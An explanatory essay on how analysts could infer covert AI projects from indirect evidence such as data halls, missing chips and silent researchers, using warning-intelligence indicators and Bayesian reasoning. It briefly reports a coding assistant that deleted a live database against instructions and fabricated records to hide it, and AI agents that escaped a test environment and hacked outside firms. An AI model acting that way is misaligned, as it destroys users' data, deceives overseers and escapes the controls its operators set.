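# Detecting Covert AI Development from Indirect Evidence

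## Covert AI development and the idea of a warning indicator

Covert AI development is work on artificial intelligence whose existence, scale or capability the developer hides from those who would object to it. Outsiders who suspect a covert project rarely see the AI system itself. They have to judge whether the project exists from indirect evidence, such as a new building, a rise in electricity use, chips that nobody can account for or a researcher who has stopped publishing, and sometimes they see nothing at all. Analysts in military intelligence and arms control have dealt with similar problems for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

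### Three kinds of hidden developer

The clearest case of covert AI development is a state that breaks an agreement it signed to limit AI development. No such agreement is in force, but drafts exist, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A state in breach would hide an undeclared facility, or the true use of a declared one, from treaty partners and inspectors. A state that has signed no agreement may also work in secret, to surprise a rival with a military or economic advantage. It then hides its work from the rival's intelligence services, which have no right to inspect its facilities.

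A company usually cannot hide that it develops AI, but it can hide how capable its unreleased models are, how it trains them, and how much of its research AI systems now carry out. Regulators, customers, competitors and the public may not know these things, though disclosure laws cover some of them. Companies used to disclose more. The Noahpinion post *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data of its model GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed results in 2022 on how capability grows with computing power and data. A project is covert if the company hides something from people who would object if they knew, which goes beyond ordinary trade secrecy, but the difference is hard to judge from outside.

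An underground group evades the rules of the country it works in, and hides its existence, its location and the origin of its chips from police and regulators. Unlike foreign inspectors, these authorities can search premises and read bank records. The group's project would probably be smaller than a state's. A government may shelter or deliberately ignore such a group, which would make it hard for foreign observers to tell a criminal project from an official one.

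### What AI development requires

Developers create frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of a given time, through training. Computers process enormous amounts of text, code, images and other data, and adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. In later stages, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. All this takes chips, electricity, buildings, money, skilled people and data. Each may leave a trace, though some traces are much fainter than others.

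Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper by the developer of the Claude models on competition between the United States and China, ranks access to chips as the most important ingredient in AI development. The processing power used to train or run AI systems is called compute. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed collections into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the compute of a single H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. For example, 10,000 chips that each run at half the speed of an H100 equal 5,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because memory and the links between chips matter as well as speed.

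A data centre's chips determine how much electricity it needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server. That total is roughly the average use of 100,000 American homes, and it excludes cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, so 100,000 H100-equivalents may draw less than 100,000 actual H100s. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Construction since then must have raised the number considerably. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,700 H100s.

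Nearly all of this power turns into heat, so the chips need buildings with heavy cooling equipment, as well as a strong grid connection or generators. How well satellites and infrared cameras can pick out such buildings is a separate question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres also contain many specialised components besides chips. The firms that supply these components keep records. At 30,000 dollars each, a price that press reports have often given for the H100, 100,000 chips cost 3 billion dollars, excluding land and transformers, and sums of that size have to pass through somebody's budget.

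A covert AI project would involve many people besides researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists data-centre operators, heating and cooling technicians, and hardware vendors, any of whom may talk. The draft also predicts whistleblowers, because states would sign such a treaty only when worry about AI was widespread, and some people who knew of a violation would share that worry. This is more plausible for a workforce of thousands than for a small team chosen for loyalty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), attributes the recent speed of progress mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A hidden project that could use such systems might need fewer researchers, leaving fewer people who could expose it, while its need for chips would stay the same or grow.

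Data probably leaves the faintest trace of all. Much of it is public, and collecting it looks like ordinary internet traffic.

### Grabo's indicator lists

Warning intelligence is the branch of intelligence work that tries to establish in advance whether an adversary is preparing hostile action. Its standard text is by Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst from 1942 to 1980 who spent most of that time on warning. She wrote it in the early 1970s as a classified textbook, and a shorter version was later made public. That version, *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), explains the field's central tool, the indicator list. Any country preparing for war will or may take certain steps, such as supplying, moving and alerting its forces, and often preparing its own public. Analysts list these steps beforehand, as specifically as they can, and then watch for them.

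Grabo names three sources for the items on an indicator list. The first is logic and long historical precedent, from which analysts can work out what any country would have to do to prepare for war. The second is knowledge of how the particular country organises and runs its forces. The third is the country's behaviour in a recent real crisis, preferably one that ended in war, because analysts can be sure the preparations were serious only if war followed. Analysts refined several items on their Warsaw Pact lists after the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. There is almost no evidence of this third kind for covert AI projects, so a list has to rest on what the technology requires and how developers build AI openly, with some help from the history of other secret programmes.

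Grabo also acknowledges that even a major mobilisation may involve only a small part of the steps on a full indicator list, and that the best collection system will detect only some of those. An item belongs on the list even if observers will probably never detect it, since they may get lucky. Analysts once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range ones, but experience led them to stop. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on 20 and 21 August 1968 had been ready at the border since early May, whereas the preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt of 1956 took a few days. Grabo insists that ticking off items has never produced a warning by itself, because somebody has to work out what the items mean together.

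### A short list for a hidden AI project

Suppose a country has agreed to declare every AI data centre above 10 megawatts, and a foreign analyst wants to know whether it is running an undeclared one. A short list of warning indicators, based mostly on what AI development requires, might look like this.

| Indicator | Where a trace might appear | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A large hall with heavy cooling equipment goes up at an undeclared site | Satellite and infrared images, building permits | A factory, or a data centre for other work |
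| Power supply to one place grows by tens of megawatts with no known customer | Grid data, new substations or generators | Industrial growth |
| Thousands of advanced chips drop out of sales records | Supply-chain records, black-market reports | Resale, or bad bookkeeping |
| Makers of cooling, power or network equipment fill large orders for an unnamed buyer | Company filings, suppliers' documents | Commercial confidentiality |
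| Several specialists in large-scale training stop publishing and name no new employer | Publications, job advertisements, conference programmes | A start-up that has not announced itself |
| An employee or contractor reports a hidden project | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, leaks | A grudge, or a misunderstanding |

Several of these traces fall under open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as commercial satellite images, permits, company filings and job advertisements.

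Suppose a satellite image from March shows a new hall beside a substation, and an audit in June reveals that 8,000 chips went missing the previous November. Grabo advises the analyst to file each item under the date it happened, not the date the news arrived. In that order, the chips disappear four months before the hall appears in the image, which would fit a project that secured its hardware early. Filing the reports in the order they arrived would have obscured this sequence. The two facts may still be unrelated. Smugglers may have sold the chips abroad, and the hall may belong to a battery maker. How much the facts should change the analyst's estimate depends on their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable they are if a covert project exists than if none does.

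Warning indicators are easier to interpret for war than for covert AI development. Armies rarely mass at a border for ordinary reasons, but companies all over the world build and publicize large, power-hungry data centers. Most indicators on an AI list describe things that also happen constantly in the open, and they usually become suspicious because something is missing, such as a declaration, a customer or a named buyer.

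### Indicator and indication

Grabo distinguishes between "indicator" and "indication", which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. An indicator is a step that the observer expects and has put on the list. An indication is information that the step is taking place, and it may be a confirmed fact, a photograph, a rumour, or the absence of something. In the example above, "thousands of chips drop out of sales records" is the indicator and the audit in June is the indication.

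*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which the Institute for Security and Technology published in February, applies the distinction to AI. It defines indicators by the question "What should we watch for?" and indications by the question "What are we seeing happen?" The report is about the behaviour of AI systems and the danger that operators lose control of them, not about secret projects. Its seven indicators include deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. One of its indications is a 2025 case in which a coding assistant deleted a live database against explicit instructions and then created more than 4,000 fake user records to cover up the deletion. The two definitions carry over to the search for hidden projects, but the specific indicators do not, because a developer working in public could produce systems that behave like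 this and a covert project could produce well-behaved ones.

The report also illustrates a difficulty with the method. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based their indicators partly on trends already visible at AI companies and in deployed systems, so it is not very surprising that all seven have matching indications. This does no harm when the aim is to describe known behaviour. Someone looking for a hidden project has to be stricter and list the indicators before making the observations, because adding an indicator afterwards is not a prediction.

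### False alarms, misses and confirmation bias

A false alarm is a conclusion that a covert project exists when it does not, and a miss is a failure to conclude that one exists when it does. An analyst who accepts weaker evidence will miss fewer projects but raise more false alarms, and no choice of threshold eliminates both errors. Real warnings can also be partly right, for instance about a project's existence but not its size, and *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the habit of classifying them as successes or failures. "False alarm" and "miss" are still useful terms for saying which way a judgement went wrong.

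An analyst can be right most of the time and still be useless for detecting covert projects. Grabo remarks that daily reports of a normal situation tend to be correct even when their writers have no current information, because the situation is normal about 95 per cent of the time. The reports are accurate because of the base rate. For covert AI projects, the base rate is how common such projects are among comparable cases, before anyone looks at specific evidence. If they are rare, an observer who always answers "no project" will nearly always be right but will miss every project that exists.

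Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. Grabo thought the resulting refusal to accept unwelcome evidence was far more common than most people suspect. An experienced colleague told her, "People just will not believe their indications." She lists Korea in 1950, Suez and Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Egyptian attack on Israel in 1973 as crises in which there were indications, but too many people could not believe them.

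The bias can also favour alarm. Critics accused warning analysts of crying wolf and of linking events just because they happened at the same time. Grabo replied that well-informed warning analysts had often calmed a scare, and that after a crisis more of the information usually turned out to be relevant than people had thought. The second point is weaker than it looks because it rests on crises that did happen, and anyone who starts from those will find many neglected clues and few false ones. An analyst who already suspects a hidden AI project can treat every unexplained hall and every silent researcher as evidence of it, just as the sceptics of 1973 explained away Egyptian troop movements because they didn't expect an attack.

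### Why the question became practical in 2026

For most of AI's history, nobody had much reason to check whether a rival was secretly developing AI, because nobody had promised to limit development. That began to change in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that ever become necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The obstacle is the prisoner's dilemma mentioned in the Axios headline. Each developer might accept a slower pace if the others did, but one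 that slows down alone risks falling behind.

In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Companies would admit outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and limits, and finally democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Embedded evaluators can report on the company that admits them, but not on an undeclared laboratory. To detect one, observers must still rely on indirect evidence such as data halls, chips and researchers who stop publishing. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China, estimate that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and argue that a covert project on smuggled chips could not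 keep pace with projects run openly. If so, failing to detect a covert project would do less harm than many people fear, but the claim depends on how much compute a state could hide.

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to set up a channel for incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Donald Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A false alarm about a secret project would be a serious misunderstanding. Later that month, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how each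 country could check the other's commitments. It found that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both sides still need research and testing. Until those arrangements exist, each government has to judge the other largely from the outside.

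## What an indicator, or silence, can prove

Observers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a new hall, a gap in a chip dealer's books, or years of fruitless searching should change their estimate of the probability that a covert project exists. The rule is simple, but analysts often have to guess the numbers it requires, and a modest difference between two guesses can reverse the conclusion.

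### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister, and CIA analysts took an interest in it during the Cold War. Zlotnick observed in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that intelligence has to work from incomplete evidence, so its conclusions usually come with hedges such as "very likely" or "better than even chance". Numbers are easier to combine and to check afterwards than these phrases. *Theorem for Prediction*, another CIA article, uses three letters to describe the rule, in effect R = P × L, where P is the prior odds (before the new evidence), L is the likelihood ratio, and R is the revised odds.

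Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Suppose an analyst believes that 5 per cent of comparable countries run a covert AI project, so the prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A satellite image then shows a large hall with heavy cooling equipment at an undeclared site. The analyst judges that such a hall would turn up in 40 per cent of countries with a covert project and 10 per cent of countries without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 40/10, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17 per cent.

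Counting countries gives the same result. Of 100 countries, 5 have a covert project, and 2 of those have a hall. Of the other 95, an average of 9.5 also have a hall. So 2 of the 11.5 countries with a hall have a covert project.

Evidence that is four times as likely with a covert project as without one makes the project 80 per cent probable only if the base rate was 50 per cent, but people commonly conclude 80 per cent whatever the base rate. Another mistake is to ask only how well the evidence fits a covert project, and not how well it fits the absence of one. If electricity use is growing in 90 per cent of countries with a covert project and in 85 per cent of the rest, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so observing growth barely moves the estimate from 5 per cent.

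The base rate is the hardest number to defend, because nobody has a list of past covert AI projects to count. An analyst might use the share of states that have cheated on arms treaties, or the share of technically able states that started secret weapons programmes, which would give different answers. The hall raises the estimate to only about 4 per cent if the base rate is 1 per cent, but to 50 per cent if the base rate is 20 per cent. Analysts who agree completely about the image can therefore still reach different conclusions about the country, which is a good reason to state the base rate and the likelihood ratio separately.

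It also helps to estimate the base rate before imagining how the project might work. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter on the psychology of intelligence analysis, warns that constructing a detailed scenario makes an event easier to imagine and therefore seem more probable. Bayes' rule does not correct a bad estimate used as an input. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, CIA analysts who had used the method on several problems acknowledged that it had many limitations. They found their study of the Middle East, the most complex of the three studies, the least satisfying.

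### Two reports from one source

Suppose an audit then finds that thousands of chips have gone missing. If this finding is also four times as likely with a covert project as without one, and is independent of the image, the odds rise to 16 to 19, or a probability of about 46 per cent. Independent here means that if we already knew whether the project existed, seeing one report would not change how likely we thought the other was.

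Suppose the second report is instead a newspaper article about a new hall, and the journalist got the story from the firm that sold the satellite image. The article would have appeared whether or not the hall had anything to do with AI, so its likelihood ratio, given the image, is 1, and the estimate stays at about 17 per cent.

Many real cases fall in between. The general method is to estimate how much likelier each new report is if there is a covert project than if there isn't, given everything already in the file. If the second report is 1.5 times likelier instead of 4 times, the combined ratio is 6 and the estimate rises to 24 per cent. Making that judgement requires knowing where the reports came from, but agencies often hide their sources even from their own analysts. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, much of the alarming material on mobile biological laboratories came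 from one informant.

Reports from separate sources can also be dependent, because they may share an innocent explanation. For example, a battery factory could explain a large hall, a new substation and a big order for cooling equipment. An analyst who gives each a likelihood ratio of 4 and multiplies them gets a combined ratio of 64 and an estimate of 77 per cent, but the correct estimate may be close to the 17 per cent that the hall alone justified. Missing chips or an employee's testimony would add more than another sign of heavy industry, since a battery factory explains neither.

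### Screening a thousand sites

Inspectors and intelligence agencies often have to search many sites, rather than assess one country as the analyst has done so far. When few of the sites are covert, even a test that sounds excellent can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one site in 1,000 is covert, and a test based on satellite and infrared images catches 95 per cent of covert sites and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 sites, the test will probably flag the covert one, but it will also flag about 20 of the 999 innocent ones, so only about 4.5 per cent of flags will be correct.

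The likelihood ratio of a flag is 95 divided by 2, or 47.5, which makes it far stronger evidence than the hall in the earlier example. The result is still so low because the base rate is low. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* gives a contrasting medical example, in which one person in five is sick. The sick are only three times as likely as the healthy to test positive, yet a positive result means a 43 per cent chance of illness.

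Better sensitivity would hardly help the inspectors. If a test caught every covert site but flagged 2 per cent of the others, only about 4.8 per cent of its flags would be correct. Cutting the share of other sites wrongly flagged from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make nearly half of the flags correct. Much of the work of finding hidden data centres is therefore learning to recognise and rule out factories, warehouses and ordinary data centres.

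The number of candidates is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, cites Pilz and Heim's estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, with a 70 per cent confidence interval of 335 to 1,325. That estimate covers only labelled data centres, and a hidden one might be unlabelled or falsely labelled. According to the survey, detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable as the size threshold falls, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. If the search for one covert site had to cover 10,000 buildings instead of 1,000, the same test would raise about 200 false flags, and fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

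Screening is still useful as a first step because it cuts 1,000 sites to about 21, which inspectors may be able to examine one by one. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would raise the probability that a site flagged by both is covert to about 69 per cent, though only 90 per cent of covert sites would be flagged by both. Here too, the tests may not be independent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some methods of finding buried facilities may not, on their own, distinguish data centres from other underground construction. Repeating such a survey would flag the same tunnels and bunkers again.

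### What a failed search is worth

The same rule applies when observers find nothing. The likelihood ratio of silence is the probability of finding nothing if a covert project exists, divided by the probability of finding nothing if none does. When false alarms are rare, the second probability is close to 1, so the ratio is roughly equal to the first.

How much silence lowers the probability of a covert project depends on how likely the search was to detect one. If a foreign intelligence service has a 20 per cent chance each year of detecting a project in the country with a base rate of 5 per cent, the chance that a project would escape detection for five years is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Five years without a detection would then lower the odds of a project from 1:19 to 0.33:19, and the probability from 5 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. If the yearly chance of detection is only 5 per cent, a project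 would escape for five years 77 per cent of the time, and the same silence would lower the probability only to about 3.9 per cent.

It is difficult to measure how well a search finds hidden things. A service can test its methods on data centres whose locations it already knows, but their owners were not trying to hide them. Suppose the service considers it equally likely that its yearly chance of detection is 20 per cent or practically zero. Five years without a detection then reduce the estimated probability of a hidden project only to 3.4 per cent. Even an endless silence could not reduce it below 2.6 per cent, because there could still be projects that this search cannot find. After a few years, a new search method may be more useful than another year of the old one.

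A site's absence from a public catalogue can be weak evidence that it does not exist. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research group Epoch AI has identified facilities that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, concentrating on sites large and visible enough to verify from public sources. If a covert site had the same 15 per cent chance of appearing in such a catalogue, its absence would lower a 5 per cent estimate of the probability that it exists to 4.3 per cent. A covert site presumably has a smaller chance of appearing, so its absence would lower the estimate even less.

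Silence from insiders can be stronger evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews can add confidence that no secret AI development is taking place. Silence adds more confidence when the suspected project would need a larger workforce. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each employee has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year, and that they decide independently. A project with 1,000 employees then has a 63 per cent chance of a leak each year, while a project with 50 has about a 5 per cent chance. Five years without a leak would nearly rule out the large project but leave the small one almost as probable as before. The true chance of an employee talking would be much lower in a country where talking leads to prison.

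An analyst also has to count the indicators that are absent when another has appeared. Suppose one of six independent indicators has appeared, with a likelihood ratio of 4. If each of the five absences is 0.8 times as probable under a covert project as without one, the combined ratio is only 1.3, which raises the estimated probability of a covert project from 5 to about 6.5 per cent. Counting only the indicator that appeared would raise it to about 17 per cent.

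### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

The best-known inference from silence concerns the atomic bomb. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. After Germany invaded in June 1941, Flyorov trained as an air force engineer but kept trying to revive Soviet work on nuclear fission. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes how he noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped carrying papers on uranium fission and chain reactions. He found no new results after the autumn of 1941 and concluded that these countries were secretly developing nuclear weapons. He wrote to physicists, to officials and finally, in 1942, to Stalin.

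He was right about the United States and Britain. The story has become a standard example of how secrecy can reveal what it is meant to hide, but historians doubt that his letter had much effect. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the early British calculations, wrote in a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books that it was unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Shamberg states that it did not play a decisive role, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's short biography, *Georgy Flerov*, adds that Stalin may never have seen it.

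Espionage had already supplied much more information. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018, explains that a Soviet agent in London passed on the MAUD report, a British committee's finding that a uranium bomb was feasible. It reached Moscow in October 1941, about half a year before Flyorov's letter, but the Soviet government did not act on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report. Information about German work on a bomb then arrived by a different route, and on 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

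Chernyshev (2025), who works at Russia's nuclear weapons centre, calls intelligence paramount to the Soviet project between 1941 and 1945. Khariton and Smirnov, two veterans of Soviet physics, however, argue in *The Khariton version* that former intelligence officers have exaggerated their own role. This dispute is mainly about who deserves credit for building the bomb, and it does not show that Flyorov's letter was central to the 1942 decision after all.

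Leonid Kvasnikov, who directed scientific and technical espionage for the Soviet foreign intelligence service, noticed the same gap in the journals. Shamberg reports that he too suspected secret military work and asked his officers in the United States, England, France and Germany to find the research centres involved. Kvasnikov's conclusion did not make Flyorov's any more probable, since both men had reasoned from the same missing papers. But the silence was still useful, because it took little effort to notice and showed him where to send spies, who could bring back better evidence.

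Flyorov's argument was less reliable than its success suggests. Germany had also gone quiet, and it had a nuclear research project, but by Holloway's account it had essentially decided not to build a bomb. Soviet fission research was nearly silent too, because physicists had joined the army or moved to urgent war work. Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, was protecting ships against magnetic mines. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated in 1941 that a bomb might need only 10 kilograms of uranium, but the German invasion prevented their paper from being published. An American who applied Flyorov's reasoning to the Soviet Union at the end of 1941 would have inferred a bomb project that did not yet exist.

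Flyorov's inference also benefited from a high base rate. Physicists in several countries knew that fission might yield a bomb, and their governments were at war or preparing for it. Holloway counts four countries that made a decision about the bomb during the war, and three of them started some kind of project. Even if the silence had a likelihood ratio of only 2, it would have raised a prior probability of 50 per cent to 67 per cent, but it would have raised a prior of 5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

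### Would vanishing experts reveal a secret AI project?

People who speculate about a secret "Manhattan Project" for AI often suggest watching for prominent researchers who drop out of public view. This applies Flyorov's idea to people instead of papers, and it has the same weakness. Researchers stop publishing because they fall ill, retire, become managers, have children, found a start-up or turn to a problem that takes years. They may also join a company that keeps its results private, as the leading AI companies increasingly do. A missing reply can have several explanations too. The bookseller Ptak quotes a Soviet account in which the lack of any American response to Flyorov's own 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb. Ptak points out that Stalin's pact with Hitler at the time gave the Americans another reason not to respond.

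A rough calculation suggests what tracking experts could detect. Suppose observers follow 2,000 specialists in large-scale training, and 3 per cent of them, or 60, go quiet every year for ordinary reasons. A covert project that recruited another 30 would raise the number to 90. If people went quiet independently of one another, the yearly total would normally vary by about 8 in either direction, so a jump of 30 would stand out clearly, but a project that recruited only 8 would not.

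Specialists do not go quiet independently of one another, however, because a single company could silence 30 of them in a week by banning publication. The total number who go quiet is far more informative than any single case. The chance that a particular specialist goes quiet is 3 per cent without the project and 4.5 per cent with it, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If one named person went quiet, however famous, that would raise a 5 per cent estimate that the project exists to only about 7 per cent.

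Where the experts have gone matters more than whether they have stopped publishing. *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a CIA history of the search for the Soviet bomb project, describes a report that arrived from London four days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Gustav Hertz, a German Nobel laureate who had discovered a method of separating isotopes, had flown to Moscow four weeks earlier. Another prominent scientist, Adolf Thiessen, was waiting in a Soviet camp with eighteen fellow workers for transport to Russia. The report gave Western intelligence a real lead because it included names, a destination, a group moving together and, in Hertz's case, a skill closely tied to making bomb material. Analysts get none of these details when an AI researcher merely stops posting papers.

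The leading researchers are all still visible, which is some evidence against a covert project, but not much. If a covert project had a 30 per cent chance of causing a noticeable disappearance, the absence of one would lower the estimated probability of a project from 5 to about 3.6 per cent. The chance of a noticeable disappearance could well be smaller than 30 per cent, since a project might hire engineers who never published, and AI systems can now do some of the research themselves. Even a known scientist's real job can stay hidden for a long time. Khariton became head of the Soviet weapons laboratory in 1946, and Holloway thinks this did not become known until the 1980s.

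### Wohlstetter's signals and noise

Flyorov had one faint clue to interpret, while the American officials who failed to foresee the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 had many. Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, studied that failure in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), and RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) credits her with the theory that officials did not see the signals amid the noise. A signal is evidence that points to what is going to happen, and noise is the irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory material around it.

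As History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises the argument, the United States had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a possible target, but other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not win.

Bayes' rule helps explain why more information did not solve the problem. Evidence that Japan was preparing for war was about equally probable whether the target was Hawaii or the Philippines, so it made war more likely but did little to show where it would begin. An analyst looking for a covert AI project has the same difficulty with missing chips, which smuggling could explain just as well. To tell the two explanations apart, the analyst needs evidence that is probable under one and improbable under the other, such as a large new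 power supply with no known customer.

The planners' disbelief is a base-rate problem. Anyone who starts from a probability of one in 1,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to reach even odds, and no evidence can persuade someone who starts from zero. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book, as reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, attributes the danger more to "a poverty of expectations", a routine obsession with a few familiar dangers, than to a lack of skill at reading signals. This seems right about Pearl Harbor, but it doesn't justify a high base rate for everything frightening. In the screening example, one site in 1,000 was covert by assumption, and an inspector who ignored that would have accused about twenty innocent operators. A low base rate is reasonable when it comes from comparable cases, but much less so when it comes only from finding the event hard to imagine.

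### When to act

A government that estimates the probability of a covert project at 17 per cent still has to decide whether to confront the suspected country, and that depends on how much harm each possible error would do. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a miss, and p the probability that the project exists. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions do no harm.

If the government acts, it makes a mistake only when there is no project, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does not act, it makes a mistake only when there is one, and the expected cost is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Rearranged, this gives a threshold:

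p > F / (F + M)

If a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The government should not act on the base rate of 5 per cent alone. The single image of the hall raised the estimate to 17 per cent, so the government should act on it, even though the alarm will probably be false. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and even two independent indications would leave the estimate just short of it.

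The harm assigned to a miss, M, should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a diplomatic confrontation would prevent only half of the damage from a covert project, M falls from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold rises to about 18 per cent, slightly above the estimate. The right decision is then to hold back, although the evidence has not changed. People who agree about the evidence may therefore still disagree about whether to raise an alarm, because they disagree about whether the response would work.

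Different responses also have different thresholds. An unfounded request for an inspection does less damage than an unfounded public accusation. If it does a fifth of the damage, and an inspection would be just as effective at stopping a real project, the threshold falls from 10 to about 2 per cent. A site flagged in the screening example has a 4.5 per cent chance of being covert, which would justify an inspection but not an accusation.

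The formula leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which returns to Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who has seen some signals and must choose between alerting a decision maker and waiting to learn more. Suppose the government with the 17 per cent estimate can take a closer look at the hall, using a test as accurate as the one in the screening example. A positive result would raise the estimate to about 91 per cent and a negative one would lower it to about 1 per cent. Because the 10 per cent threshold lies between them, the result would determine what the government does, and the test is worth doing if it is cheap and quick enough. If both results would leave the estimate above the threshold, the government would do the same thing either way, and waiting would only give a real project more time.

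## How concealment and deception distort the evidence

The calculations for the hall and the missing chips assumed that nobody was trying to influence what the analyst saw. A covert developer has good reason to try, and so does a rival who wants an innocent country to look guilty.

### Denial and deception

Denial means keeping true information from observers, and deception means giving them false or misleading information. A government that closes a region to foreign diplomats while troops move through it practises denial. If it also announces a military exercise there to explain the troops, it practises deception.

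*Deception*, a paper by Davis and Grabo for a 1972 seminar of American military planners, observes that the Soviet Union used denial routinely but active deception more sparingly. It always hid its true defence spending and the names of its units in East Germany. Constant lying would have left it without the credibility it needed for an important lie. For years, it had announced its exercises in Eastern Europe accurately. Then, in the summer of 1968, it announced several exercises as cover for the forces gathering to invade Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts reported them as real exercises, and some still did after the invasion.

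Closed states routinely hide so much that secrecy by itself is weak evidence of a covert AI project. A state that refuses to discuss any of its data centres would probably refuse whether or not it had a project, so the likelihood ratio of a refusal is close to 1.

*Cheating and Deception* (Bell and Whaley, 1982) uses a broader sense of deception that includes denial, and divides it into hiding the real and showing the false. A deceiver can hide something by masking it so that nobody sees it, repackaging it as something else, or dazzling observers with confusing detail. To show something false, the deceiver can mimic a real thing, invent a new one, or set up a decoy that draws attention elsewhere. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, uses the same six categories. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) makes the same basic division but calls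 the two parts dissimulation and simulation.

Concealment mostly leads inspectors to miss real projects. False evidence can lead to either a missed project or a false alarm, since a decoy may draw inspectors away from a real site, and a state with no project may pretend to have one. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) mentions Soviet efforts to make rivals overestimate Soviet military strength.

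### Adding doubt or creating false certainty

Daniel and Herbig distinguish two kinds of deception by their effect on the target. Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies simulated threats to Scandinavia, Italy, the eastern Mediterranean and other parts of France, which helped persuade Germany to keep forces in Norway and the Balkans. Misleading deception makes the target confident of something false. Before Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, its deception left Stalin, in Whaley's words, "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Germany had passed off the build-up on the border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain, and had encouraged Stalin's belief that an ultimatum would precede any attack.

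Misleading deception pushes an analyst's estimated probability of a covert AI project far in the wrong direction, while deception that creates ambiguity keeps it near the base rate however many reports come in. Ambiguity is also harmful because it makes waiting for one more report seem sensible every time, and each delay gives a real project extra time.

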